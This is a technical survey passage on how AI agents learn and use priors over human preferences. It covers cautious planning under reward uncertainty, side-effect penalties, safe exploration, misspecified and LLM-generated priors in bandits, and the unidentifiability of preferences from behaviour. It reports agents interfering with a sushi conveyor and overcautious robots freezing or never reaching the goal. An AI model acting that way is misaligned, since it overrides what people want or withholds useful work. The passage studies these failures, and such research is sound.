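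The robot can look for the worst weights once for the whole route or separately at every step. Searching at every step proved much more reliable. Suppose a route crosses three unfamiliar surfaces, and each has an independent chance of 0.1 of being dangerous. Only one sample in a thousand marks all three as dangerous, but a search at every step can use a different sample for each surface.

Comparing worst cases also requires a common zero point, because adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change which route is best under it but can change which of several reward functions looks worst. An uncertain robot tends to stay where it is if the starting position counts as zero under every hypothesis, and to return to what it did in the test environment if its average behaviour there counts as zero. The second choice worked best in the trials, probably because the new maps closely resembled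 the old ones.

The trials used grid maps with dirt and grass in the test environment and added 5% lava in deployment. A robot that took the stated reward literally often drove into the lava, while the cautious robot mostly avoided it. In another version, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. Both sensors had been accurate in the test environment, so the cautious robot chose a target that both identified. The method also worked when the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 raw sensor readings. It did less well when a classifier first labelled every patch of ground as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to infer the rewards from behaviour planned on those labels instead of the raw readings, which made it harder for the robot to work out where it was uncertain.

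A milder rule subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) illustrates it with a small grid in which the agent knows the reward of every tile but one. That tile lies on the shortest route to the goal, and the prior for its reward has mean −1 and standard deviation 10. The agent sees one expert demonstration, which is consistent with either route being better. The paper's method, QVIRL, then computes a posterior for the total reward that each action leads to.

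| Route | Average | Average minus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut across the unknown tile | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| Detour over known tiles | 5.2 | about 5 |

An agent that uses the average score takes the shortcut, while the cautious agent goes around. The demonstration had already removed much of the uncertainty. Under the original prior, subtracting two standard deviations would have lowered the shortcut's score by at least 16. The result also depends on how many standard deviations the agent subtracts. Subtracting one would leave the shortcut at about 5.3, still slightly ahead, so somebody has to decide how much caution the owner would want.

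In a larger test by Bajgar and colleagues on 100 random grids, caution improved the worst cases only slightly and lowered average performance by more. They trained agents to do well in the worst tenth of cases under the posterior. Scores were scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy under the true reward scores 100. With QVIRL, caution raised the score in the worst tenth by 0.7 points, which could be chance, and lowered the average over the posterior by 17 points. With a slower method that samples from the exact posterior, it raised the worst-tenth score by 2.2 points and lowered the average by 4.4. How much average performance an agent loses by being cautious therefore depends partly on how accurately it represents its own uncertainty.

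### Asking about what is new

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to matter more than cautious planning. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, combines the two. The method builds on an earlier one that shows a person several candidate reward functions and asks which leads to the best behaviour in a single test environment. Liampas asks the same question about a batch of environments the agent has encountered in use. After each answer, the program updates its posterior and carries it over to the next environment and the next batch. The agent plans cautiously until the posterior is narrow.

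In simulated grids, the older method came close to the best possible behaviour after about 50 questions but never identified the true reward function, because one environment doesn't reveal every preference. The new method identified it after one question about ten environments, or after three or six questions about five environments each. The person has to answer separately for every environment, so this took between 10 and 30 answers. When Liampas introduced new features with every batch, to imitate a changing world, the agent needed about 40.

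While the agent was still very unsure about the new features, the cautious planner's rewards varied about half as much as those of a planner that used the average. But all the answers came from a program that knew the true reward, whereas a person would have to judge each candidate from the behaviour it produces, which is slower and more prone to error.

### Keeping future tasks possible

A prior can also protect things without any information about what people value. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that a broken vase matters because someone may later want the agent to put flowers in it. They give the agent an extra reward for leaving the environment in a state from which it could still carry out other tasks. Each possible future task consists of reaching one particular state, and the prior over these tasks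 is uniform. When the current task ends in state s, the extra reward is

β × average over all goals of γᴺ

where N is the number of steps from s to the goal, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the weight of future tasks relative to the current one. A goal that the agent can no longer reach contributes nothing.

Suppose a room has 100 possible states, 50 with the vase intact and 50 with it broken, and each is a possible goal with a reward of 1. Before the vase breaks, the robot can reach all of them. If each is ten steps away and γ is 0.99, the average discounted reward is 0.90. Once the vase is broken, the robot can no longer reach half the goals, and the average drops to 0.45.

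Like Ollivier's symmetric priors, this prior gives equal probability to an owner who wants the vase broken and one who wants it whole. Here the symmetry does no harm, because the irreversibility of the damage protects the vase. The robot can spare the vase now and still break it on request, but it can't restore a broken one.

The same reward can make the agent meddle, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a customer, who will eat it. Eating the sushi makes every future task that involves it impossible, so the agent takes the plate off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues correct this with a baseline policy, usually doing nothing. The agent is rewarded only for future tasks that would also have been possible if it had followed the baseline from the start. Under the baseline, the customer would have eaten the sushi, so the agent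 gains nothing by removing it.

The table shows how often trained agents interfered or caused side effects per episode in small grid worlds. In the last two worlds, the agent has to move boxes without pushing them into places it can't retrieve them from.

| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | One box | Two boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
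| For future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

Rewarding the agent for being able to return to its starting state fails when the task requires something irreversible. Once the agent collects a coin, it can't return to that state, so it loses the reward and has no further reason to be careful with the boxes. Rewarding it for being able to do many future tasks avoids this problem, but much less reliably when a neural network has to estimate the values, as it would in any larger environment.

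These figures come from the last 1,000 episodes of training, when the agents had stopped exploring. The agents started out acting at random and presumably broke the vase many times. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish side effects from safe exploration. Their reward makes a trained agent more careful, but accidents can still happen during learning unless the agent learns in a simulator.

The baseline also needs a definition, and the right one isn't always obvious. For example, a robot that stops moving while carrying a tray of glasses has not left things as they were.

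### Paralysis and traps

Cautious planning avoids everything unfamiliar, good or bad. A household robot that planned this way would not touch anything its owner had bought since its last update. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Liampas saw agents stay near their starting point and never go to the goal, a failure known as blindness to success.

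A large enough penalty on uncertainty makes a harmful action look best if the agent is sure of that action's reward but uncertain about the reward of every useful action. The worst-case rule doesn't have this flaw, but it protects people only from harms that the prior gives some probability, so a confident but wrong prior removes the protection altogether. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that records terrain only by its colour values. Probably no weighted sum of those values describes what Alice wants, so caution over the available hypotheses wouldn't help.

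In some situations, an agent also can't learn safely from experience at all. Suppose a robot faces two unmarked switches, and its first press is final. One switch gives a reward of 1 every day, and the other gives 0. If the prior gives each arrangement a probability of 0.5, the robot loses half a point per day on average, however long it runs and whatever algorithm it uses. Russo and Van Roy's bound, under which the average loss shrinks over time, doesn't apply because it is for bandits, where the agent has the same choices in every round whatever it did before. Worst-case planning doesn't help either, since both switches have the same worst case.

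AI alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy calls such irreversible mistakes traps. By her definition, an agent can learn a set of hypotheses only if some policy brings the average loss toward zero over time, whichever hypothesis is true. The hypotheses about the two switches fail this test. A better prior still helps. If the robot is 99% sure which switch is which and its prior is accurate, it loses only 0.01 points per day on average. But that knowledge can't come from the robot's own trials. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kosoy lets the agent hand some decisions to an advisor who avoids the traps. She proves that the agent can then learn with bounded regret if the numbers of states, actions and hypotheses are finite.

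### Starting from safe behaviour

A program can play a role similar to the advisor's. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give the agent a conservative policy that is safe but performs poorly, which designers can train in a simulator or on old recordings. Their method, SOOPER, lets the agent try better behaviour as long as it can still fall back on the conservative policy in time. Before each action, the program adds up

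harm so far + pessimistic estimate of the harm from taking this action and then following the safe policy

The safe policy takes over if the sum would reach a fixed budget. The estimate is pessimistic because it adds a penalty wherever the agent's model of the environment is uncertain. As the model improves, the penalty shrinks and the safe policy takes over less often.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected harm stays within the budget in every episode of training. The proof assumes that the environment changes smoothly, that the model's uncertainty estimates are correct, and that the conservative policy is safe. The practical version uses neural networks, whose uncertainty estimates can't be guaranteed to be correct. Even so, it stayed within the budget on all five simulated tasks in which the dynamics differed from those the conservative policy was trained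 on. It also stayed within the budget throughout five training runs on a remote-controlled race car, which had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. By the end of training, the car earned about twice the reward of the conservative policy.

This is stronger evidence of safety during learning than any of the experiments with priors over rewards, but it concerns a different kind of uncertainty. Somebody has already decided what counts as harm and given SOOPER a signal that measures it, so the agent mainly has to learn how the car moves. A tidying robot could use SOOPER to avoid hitting the furniture, but it would still not know that its owner cares about the jigsaw.

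An agent that knows neither the dynamics nor the reward function can make its mistakes in a simulator. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) train a simulator on recordings of past driving in a racing game. A person drives in the simulator for a few minutes, free to crash, then compares pairs of clips and says which one they prefer and whether safety was the reason. When training the reward model, the researchers treat a preference based on safety as certain, while they might treat an ordinary one as only 75% certain. The agent then uses the simulator and the reward model to plan its driving.

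In trials with real users, the safety reasons could make the deployed agent significantly safer in the ways users had named, but they sometimes reduced performance or other kinds of safety. The approach depends on recordings that cover the relevant dangers. A simulator trained only on careful driving may predict crashes badly, leaving the person to judge unrealistic accidents.

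## What happens when the prior is wrong?

A prior can be centred on the wrong value, be too narrow, or give the truth zero probability. Feedback gradually corrects a wrong centre. It does so more slowly when the prior is narrow, and it cannot raise a probability of zero.

### A wrong centre

Suppose again that the robot estimates how much its owner values care from n ratings with noise variance s². Its prior has variance t², and the prior mean is off by δ. The robot gives the ratings a share w = nt²/(nt² + s²) of its estimate and the prior mean the remaining 1 − w. Its expected squared error is then

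w² × s²/n + (1 − w)² × δ²

The first term comes from noise in the ratings and the second from the pull of the wrong mean. A robot that ignored its prior and averaged the ratings would have an expected squared error of s²/n. Comparing the two shows that the prior lowers the error only if

|δ| < √(2t² + s²/n)

Let s² = 1 and t² = 0.1, so the prior has the same weight as ten ratings, and suppose the prior mean is off by 1. The table shows the average error in the estimate caused by the wrong mean, then the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) with and without the prior.

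| Ratings | Left by the wrong mean | Typical error with the prior | Typical error without it | Largest harmless δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.45 |

With one rating, the prior still helps a little, because the rating is no more reliable than the bad guess and combining the two gives a smaller typical error than either alone. From the second rating on, the prior makes the estimate worse than the ratings alone would. After ten ratings the prior still has half the weight, so the estimate is off by 0.5 on average, and by the thousandth rating the prior hardly matters.

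### Too little spread

The same formula shows how narrow a prior can safely be. Suppose the prior mean is right for the average household, but households vary around it with variance v. The average of δ² is then v, so the prior helps on average as long as

v < 2t² + s²/n

A prior that is too wide always meets this condition. It saves fewer ratings than a prior of the right width would, but on average it does no harm. Even a prior with half the true variance is safe for any number of ratings. But if the robot's prior has a variance of 0.1 and households vary with a variance of 1, the prior does harm from the second rating on, even though its centre is right.

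A designer who is unsure how much people differ should therefore choose the wider prior. Language models tend to choose priors that are too narrow, as they did when they gave ranges for travellers' preferences.

### No probability on the truth

Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior probability, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. In the example with two kinds of owner, each careful choice multiplies the odds that the owner wants care by four. If the robot starts by giving care a probability of one in a thousand, it takes five such choices to make care more likely than speed. If it starts at one in a million, it takes ten. If it starts at zero, the robot still gives speed a probability of one after ten thousand careful choices.

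With a longer list of candidates, the posterior concentrates on whichever remaining candidate best fits the answers, and the robot becomes increasingly confident in it. Worst-case planning doesn't protect against this either.

Designers seldom rule out a possibility on purpose, but a uniform prior between two limits gives zero probability to everything outside them. A Gaussian prior over reward weights has no such limits, but it covers only the features on the designer's list. If noise isn't on the list, the prior gives zero probability to the robot's owner wanting quiet for its own sake.

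### Short tasks and long tasks

A prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives the truth even a tiny probability. That is usually sufficient if a bandit problem goes on long enough, because the agent eventually learns which action is best and the early losses become a negligible share of the total. Most personalized services don't interact with a user for that long. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh et al., 2021) gives the example of a news site that can make only a few recommendations before a new reader leaves.

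They proved a bound for such short tasks. It measures the error in the prior by its total-variation distance ε from the true distribution, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event. If 1% of owners value quiet above everything else and the robot's prior leaves them out but is otherwise right, ε is 0.01. Compared with Thompson sampling under the correct prior, Thompson sampling under the wrong one loses at most

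2 × H² × ε × B

in expected reward, where H is the number of rounds and B is the largest possible difference in average reward between two actions.

The H is squared because both the chance that the wrong prior changes an action and the loss that can follow grow with the number of rounds. In any one round, the posteriors from the two priors differ by at most 2ε on average, so the chance that the wrong prior changes the agent's action is at most 2ε. Over H rounds, the chance that it changes at least one action is at most 2Hε. Once the two agents act differently, they see different evidence, and the loss can reach B in each of the H rounds.

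With ε = 0.01 and B = 1, the bound allows a loss of 2 points over ten rounds. Over fifty rounds it allows 50 points, the most the agent could lose, so it guarantees nothing at that length or beyond. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed priors for which the loss is about a quarter of the bound, in problems with far more actions than rounds. Any general bound must therefore grow with the square of the horizon, although ordinary problems may be much less sensitive to a wrong prior. If the agent draws k hypotheses in each round and follows the most promising one, the bound is k times as large.

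Total-variation distance barely distinguishes a small probability from zero. A prior that gives the quiet-loving owners a probability of 0.0001 is 0.0099 from the true distribution, compared with 0.01 for a prior that leaves them out. Over ten rounds the two priors perform almost equally badly for these owners, but over ten years only the robot with the first prior learns what its owner wants.

Simchowitz and colleagues also ran a simulation with six actions and ten rounds per task. The true prior favoured one action, and the rewards of actions in the same group of three tended to rise and fall together. An agent whose prior treated all six actions as independent and equally good earned clearly less than agents that had learned a prior from earlier tasks. An agent that learned only the average reward of each action still earned much less than one with the correct prior, while an agent that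 also learned the correlations came close after about 5,000 practice tasks. The wrong prior here was uninformed, so the experiment measures the loss of reward from missing knowledge more than from false confidence.

### Priors from simulated people

Language models make it easy to produce a confident prior about the preferences of people who were never asked. In *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge*, Alamdari, Cao and Wilson (2024) had a language model play thousands of invented users and choose between pairs of options as each one. They trained a bandit algorithm, LinUCB, on these choices before using it with real users. LinUCB estimates each option's reward as a weighted sum of features, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the option with the highest total.

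In the first test, the bandit chose one of four styles for charity emails. Simulated choices from three smaller models reduced regret by 14% to 17% over the first 1,000 emails. GPT-4o simulated the donors too, so the result shows only that language models agree with one another.

The second test used a real survey in which 1,970 Americans chose between hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines. Here the simulated choices reduced regret by 19% to 20% over the first 1,000 decisions. With GPT-3.5 as the simulator, the reduction fell from 19.2% after 1,000 decisions to 14.9% after 2,000 and 8.1% after all 9,855. Without demographic details about the users, the reduction was still 14.8% after 1,000 decisions.

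Alamdari and colleagues warned that simulated preferences could also make a bandit perform worse than one that starts with no data. Bayley, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Jump Start or False Start?* (2026) by corrupting the simulated choices. The table shows how much regret fell on the vaccine survey when they flipped a share of GPT-4o's choices. Negative numbers mean regret rose.

| Choices flipped | 1,000 simulated choices | 10,000 simulated choices |
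|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.8% | 11.5% |
| 10% | 6.5% | 10.4% |
| 20% | 5.1% | 9.5% |
| 30% | 4.2% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 50% | −3.9% | −7.8% |
| 60% | −4.8% | −21.5% |
| 70% | −7.9% | −32.4% |

Most of the benefit survived when 30% of the simulated choices were flipped, little remained at 40%, and from 50% on the simulated choices did harm. Bayley and colleagues' analysis helps explain this sharp change. Flipping a share p of the choices multiplies the learned weights by 1 − 2p on average. At 30%, the weights all shrink to 0.4 times their original size, so the same option still ranks highest. At 50% they reach zero, and beyond that they change sign, so the bandit starts out favoring what the simulated users rejected.

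At exactly 50%, the simulated choices are as random as coin tosses and contain no information about anyone. They still do harm because LinUCB counts each one as a full observation, so it starts with too little spread around estimates that are only noise.

Bayley and colleagues also tried replacing choices at random instead of flipping them. On the vaccine survey, this never made the bandit clearly worse than a cold start, even with 70% of the choices replaced, and they conclude that random errors are mild. But when a choice is between two options, a random replacement matches the original half the time, so replacing 70% of choices is the same as flipping 35%, a level at which flips were also harmless. Replacing every choice would be the same as flipping half, which did harm.

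The thresholds of 30%, 40% and 50% also come from the vaccine survey. Bayley and colleagues repeated the test on two other surveys of Americans, one about which hypothetical immigrants to admit and one about holiday destinations. The next table shows the reduction in regret, with 95% confidence intervals, for 10,000 simulated choices and no flips.

| Simulator | Vaccines | Immigration | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
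| GPT-4o | 11.5% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 1.6 | 3.8% ± 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.5% ± 1.2 | 0.0% ± 2.2 | 2.6% ± 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 10.6% ± 1.0 | −1.4% ± 2.9 | 0.8% ± 0.9 |
| Qwen 3 | 7.1% ± 1.2 | 0.2% ± 2.1 | −2.5% ± 2.6 |

No model gave a clear benefit on immigration. Bayley and colleagues report harm without added noise in two cases, Llama on immigration and Qwen on travel. The Llama result could easily be chance. The evidence for the Qwen result is better, because Qwen also raised regret on travel with 1,000 and 3,000 simulated choices, and both of those intervals exclude zero.

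The harm with Qwen was small, but it matters more for real use than the results with flipped choices. Random flips shrink all of a model's preferences equally, whereas a model that misjudges people may give too much weight to the weather at a holiday destination and too little to the journey. That changes which option looks best, and more simulated choices make the bandit more confident in the mistake. A prior that works with 30% of choices flipped can therefore still fail if the model is consistently wrong about people.

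### Suggestive names

A language model can also choose actions itself, and its prior then comes from everything it associates with the words in its prompt. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested this in *Semantic Bandits*, using a bandit problem with three options that always gave 75, 50 and 25 points. An agent that tried each option once would therefore know which was best.

Only the options' names differed between conditions. In one condition, the names were random strings. In another, they were "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", either correctly assigned or with the best and worst options' names swapped. In a third, the names hinted at quality through general knowledge, as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert" do for fields. The table shows regret on the clothing recommendation task, where 0 means the model always chose the best option and 1 means it always chose the worst.

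| Model | Random strings | Correct ranks | Swapped ranks | Helpful hints | Swapped hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

UCB1, a standard algorithm that uses only the rewards, scored 0.15. When the names were correct, Qwen and OLMo did better than UCB1 because they chose the best option from the start. When the ranks were swapped, OLMo chose the worst option on every turn of every run.

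OLMo chose "Highest", received 25 points and never tried anything else, so it had no evidence that 25 was low and the name was misleading. A strong prior can persist in this way because it stops the agent from collecting evidence against it. When Austin and colleagues made all the rewards negative, the models explored much more. They seem to have treated any positive reward as a good result.

Gemini was mostly unaffected by the names and tried every option early on. It failed only on the hints in the clothing task, where it also had to account for the customer's tastes and climate, so harder tasks may bring the problem back in more capable models. A warning in the prompt that names might mislead increased exploration slightly, and adding an instruction to explore increased it a lot. Both usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were helpful, but the size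 of the effect varied widely, and each condition had only ten runs.

### Weaker priors and mixtures

The simplest remedy is to give the prior less weight. On the vaccine survey, cutting the simulated choices from 10,000 to 1,000 lost about a third of the benefit when GPT-4o's choices were intact, but avoided three quarters of the harm when 70% of them were flipped.

*ParetoBandit* (2026) contains a more direct test, although it doesn't involve human preferences. The task is to send each of 1,824 prompts to one of three language models, and the reward is the quality of the answer. The prior comes from earlier prompts. The inverted prior swaps the records of the best and worst models. The table shows median regret over 20 runs. An agent with no prior had a median regret of 78.2.

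| Weight of the prior | Accurate prior | Inverted prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 observations | 65.2 | 78.2 |
| 100 observations | 61.9 | 89.9 |
| 1,000 observations | 55.5 | 106.9 |

A prior worth ten observations reduced regret by 17% if it was right and did not increase it if it was inverted. The heaviest prior reduced regret by 29% if it was right and increased it by 37% if it was inverted. Going from the lightest prior to the heaviest lowers regret by 9.7 points if the prior is right and raises it by 28.7 if it is inverted, so the change lowers expected regret only if the designer is at least 75% sure that the prior isn't inverted.

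Milder errors did no harm at any prior weight. An agent with priors from mathematics problems alone, on which all three models do about equally well, still beat the agent without a prior. The latter also used a different exploration setting, so not all of the difference comes from the prior.

The agent in *ParetoBandit* also forgets. After each prompt, it reduces the weight of its prior and past evidence by 0.3%, so only about 5% of the prior's original weight is left after 1,000 prompts. This limits how long a mistake can last, but it also discards good evidence, so forgetting makes more sense for a service whose models change than for an owner with stable habits.

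A mixture keeps the strong prior and adds a broad one in case the strong one is wrong. Suppose the robot assigns 90% of its prior probability to the Gaussian with variance 0.1 and 10% to a Gaussian with the same mean and variance 10. After ten ratings whose average exactly equals the owner's true value, the errors are as follows.

| Prior mean off by | Error with the narrow prior alone | Error with the mixture |
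|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

If the mean is off by 2, the ratings are so improbable under the narrow prior that nearly all the probability moves to the broad one. An error of 1 makes the ratings less improbable, so the mixture corrects little of it. If the narrow prior is right, the broad part keeps less than 2% of the probability, so including it does almost no harm. A mixture therefore handles large errors better than moderate ones, and it can't help if the broad part also leaves out the truth. None of the bandit experiments above tested a mixture, so the case for it rests on calculations like this one and on the argument about a grain of truth.

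### Checking the prior against real answers

Another remedy is to compare the prior's predictions with what people do and to trust it less when it is wrong. In *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues (2026) do this in every round. A language model predicts the reward of the option that the bandit has chosen, before the bandit sees the result. It also predicts the rewards of the other options, and the bandit adds these predictions to its data as fractions of a real observation. Each prediction has the weight

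w = λ × exp(−η × E)

where E is a running average of the model's squared errors, λ is the highest possible weight and η sets how strongly errors count.

In a news recommendation test with five articles to choose from and 100 rounds, the bandit's regret was 32 without a language model. Adding the language model's predictions at a constant weight of 0.1 lowered regret to 26, a 19% reduction, when the prompt asked which article the reader would click, but raised it to 35 when the prompt asked a generic question about the reward of each option. With the error check switched on, regret was 33, so the check removed the whole benefit.

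Pershin and colleagues say the check was too strict and removed a useful model's influence, but their formula doesn't support this. With λ = 0.3, η = 10 and an average squared error that settled between 0.05 and 0.08, it gives the language model weights between 0.13 and 0.18, which is more than the constant setting gave it. All the results come from a single run, and a difference of six or seven clicks in 100 rounds could be chance.

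More fundamentally, squared error was a poor test of whether the model's predictions reflected anything about the reader. Only about 38% of rounds contained an article that the reader clicked, so a randomly chosen article gets a click about 7.6% of the time. A program that always predicted 7.6% would have an average squared error of 0.07 on such choices, about the same as the language model, without using any information about the reader. A useful check has to measure whether the model ranks the options correctly.

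In a second task, the bandit decided whether to eat mushrooms, with a penalty of 35 points for eating a poisonous one. Language-model predictions raised regret from 265 to 295, and to 365 when the prompt included more detail. An error check should help most in this kind of case. With the settings from the news task, a single error of five points would have cut the model's weight to almost zero. But Pershin and colleagues don't report testing the check on the mushroom task.

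A designer could also test the prior before using it. Bayley and colleagues measured how far each language model's simulated preferences were from real ones:

prior error = √((θ₀ − θ)ᵀ A (θ₀ − θ))

Here θ₀ is the set of weights learned from simulated choices, θ is the set learned from the real survey, and A represents how much simulated data supports each weight. An error in a weight therefore increases the measure more when more simulated data supports that weight. With a single weight, the measure is the error in the prior mean divided by the prior's standard deviation, up to a constant factor.

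Within each of the three surveys, ranking the four models by prior error gave the same order as ranking them by reduction in regret, which would be very unlikely by chance. But the errors aren't comparable between surveys. In the travel survey, a prior with an error of 28.9 increased regret, while in the vaccine survey, one with an error of 62.3 reduced it by 7%. Bayley and colleagues derived an error threshold below which a prior should help, but didn't calculate it for their data.

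They also needed the full survey to compute the score, and a company that already had those answers could build its prior from them. They suggest developing a lighter check for use before deployment. In a rough version, real people would make some of the choices that the language model had made for simulated ones. If the model's choices match people's 60% of the time, about 100 real choices are enough to distinguish it from a coin toss. A service with thousands of users could easily collect that many, but it is far more than one owner will answer for a tidying robot.

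A designer who generates new simulated choices with an updated model has to repeat such a test, because the new prior may not pass it. An earlier version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, from about nine months before the main experiments, reduced regret more on all three surveys than the version Bayley and colleagues used for their main results.

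## Can a prior settle what humans want?

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* that a prior over preferences is "of little use" without a rule for updating it, and that finding the rule is almost the whole problem. In Bayes' rule, the likelihood determines how evidence changes the prior.

Suppose the tidying robot starts out 90% sure that its owner values care. Owners choose the clip that matches their values 80% of the time, so one choice of the careful clip should raise this to 97%. If the robot's likelihood swaps the two kinds of owner, the same choice lowers it to 69%. A second lowers it to 36%, so two answers are enough to overturn a good prior.

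In Armstrong's own, more extreme example, an AI could give someone heroin, see them ask for more, and conclude that they want heroin. It would make this mistake if it assumed, as many methods do, that people know their reward function and act on it, apart from random mistakes. Assuming that people have a noisy impression of their own wishes is no better, because their errors are biased rather than random. It is true that people are biased and understand themselves imperfectly, but this is too vague to compute with. Somebody has to specify the biases and what counts as the same person after, say, brain surgery. Armstrong therefore wants a joint prior over the reward functions people might have and the ways they might act on them.

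### The same behaviour from opposite wishes

The objection rests on a result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). The paper describes a person as a reward function combined with a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases, and an observer sees only the behaviour.

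Suppose an owner always carries glasses one at a time and never uses a tray. At least three descriptions fit.

| How the owner chooses | Reward for one at a time | Reward for the tray | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Carry them one at a time |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Use the tray |
| Carries them one at a time whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Either |

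The owner in the middle row hates carrying glasses one at a time but does it every day. Further observation can't rule this owner out, because all three descriptions predict the same behaviour with certainty. Bayes' rule multiplies each by the same likelihood, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this to two scientific theories that make identical predictions. A scientist can use either theory, but a robot trying to help has to choose between the descriptions, because they call for different actions.

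Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every possible reward function is compatible with every possible behaviour. The one-line proof is that there is always a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. For example, doubling all the rewards leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Watching a rational person in enough different environments resolves most of the rest, but more environments may not help if we don't know how rational the person is.

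The robot can't fully protect itself by hedging either. If rewards range from −1 to 1, a wrong choice can lose 2 points. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that no policy can guarantee losing less than half the worst possible amount.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Researchers often handle this kind of ambiguity with a prior that favours simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that generates both. In the usual form of such a prior, each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's probability.

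Any pair of a planner and a reward function that explains a person's behaviour can also generate it, since a program only has to apply the planner to the reward function. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself, but some useless pairs are hardly more complex. In one, the reward function gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, and the planner takes the action with the highest reward. Under this description people never make mistakes, so someone who drops a glass wanted to drop it.

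A sensible description needs more information, because it has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment, people offered different prices for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full description would have to include such differences. People also disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is probably much more complex than the useless ones.

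They also show that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function takes only a short instruction, so the intended pair and its opposite have similar complexity. A difference of only ten bits would still make one pair about a thousand times as probable as the other, but nothing in the argument suggests that such a difference would favour the intended pair.

All this depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the shortest program generates the intended pair, and a simplicity prior would then favor that pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable but acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

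### Assumptions people can argue about

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for the smallest sufficient set.

*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* accepts that any set of assumptions about human psychology will be partly wrong and examines how much harm the errors do. For example, a program might assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, when in fact they give extra weight to the immediate present. If a roughly correct model of psychology leads to a roughly correct reward function, inverse reinforcement learning may work. If small errors in the model can lead to large errors in the reward function, researchers should probably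 give up on the method, according to the essay.

The assumption that people are better than chance at getting what they want is easy to defend. Suppose one of the two ways to carry glasses, chosen at random, has a reward of 1 and the other has 0. A planner that takes the higher reward always gets 1, one that ignores rewards averages 0.5, and one that takes the lower reward always gets 0. A prior that favours effective planners makes the self-defeating owner very improbable, but unfortunately it also favours the owner who never makes a mistake.

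Other kinds of evidence can correct this. An owner who drops a glass, swears and fetches a dustpan probably didn't mean to drop it. An owner who uses a tray on weekday mornings, prefers the careful clip and complains about being late probably values care but is short of time. Swearing and complaining are also behaviour, so the theorem applies to them. They count as evidence only if we assume that most complaints are sincere. Few people would dispute that assumption, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that what people say about their values can depend on the order of the questions.

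### What a comparison reflects

Researchers can test a likelihood by giving people a reward function and asking which behavior they prefer. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) taught people a game in which a delivery van earns $50 for reaching its destination, loses $50 for hitting a sheep and usually pays for each move. The players then compared pairs of short clips. After excluding players who had misunderstood the game, Knox and colleagues had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

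The usual Bradley–Terry likelihood compares the total reward within each clip. Knox and colleagues proposed comparing how much reward the van's choices give up, which they call the clip's regret. If chance plays no part in the game, it is

regret = V(start) − (reward in the clip + V(end))

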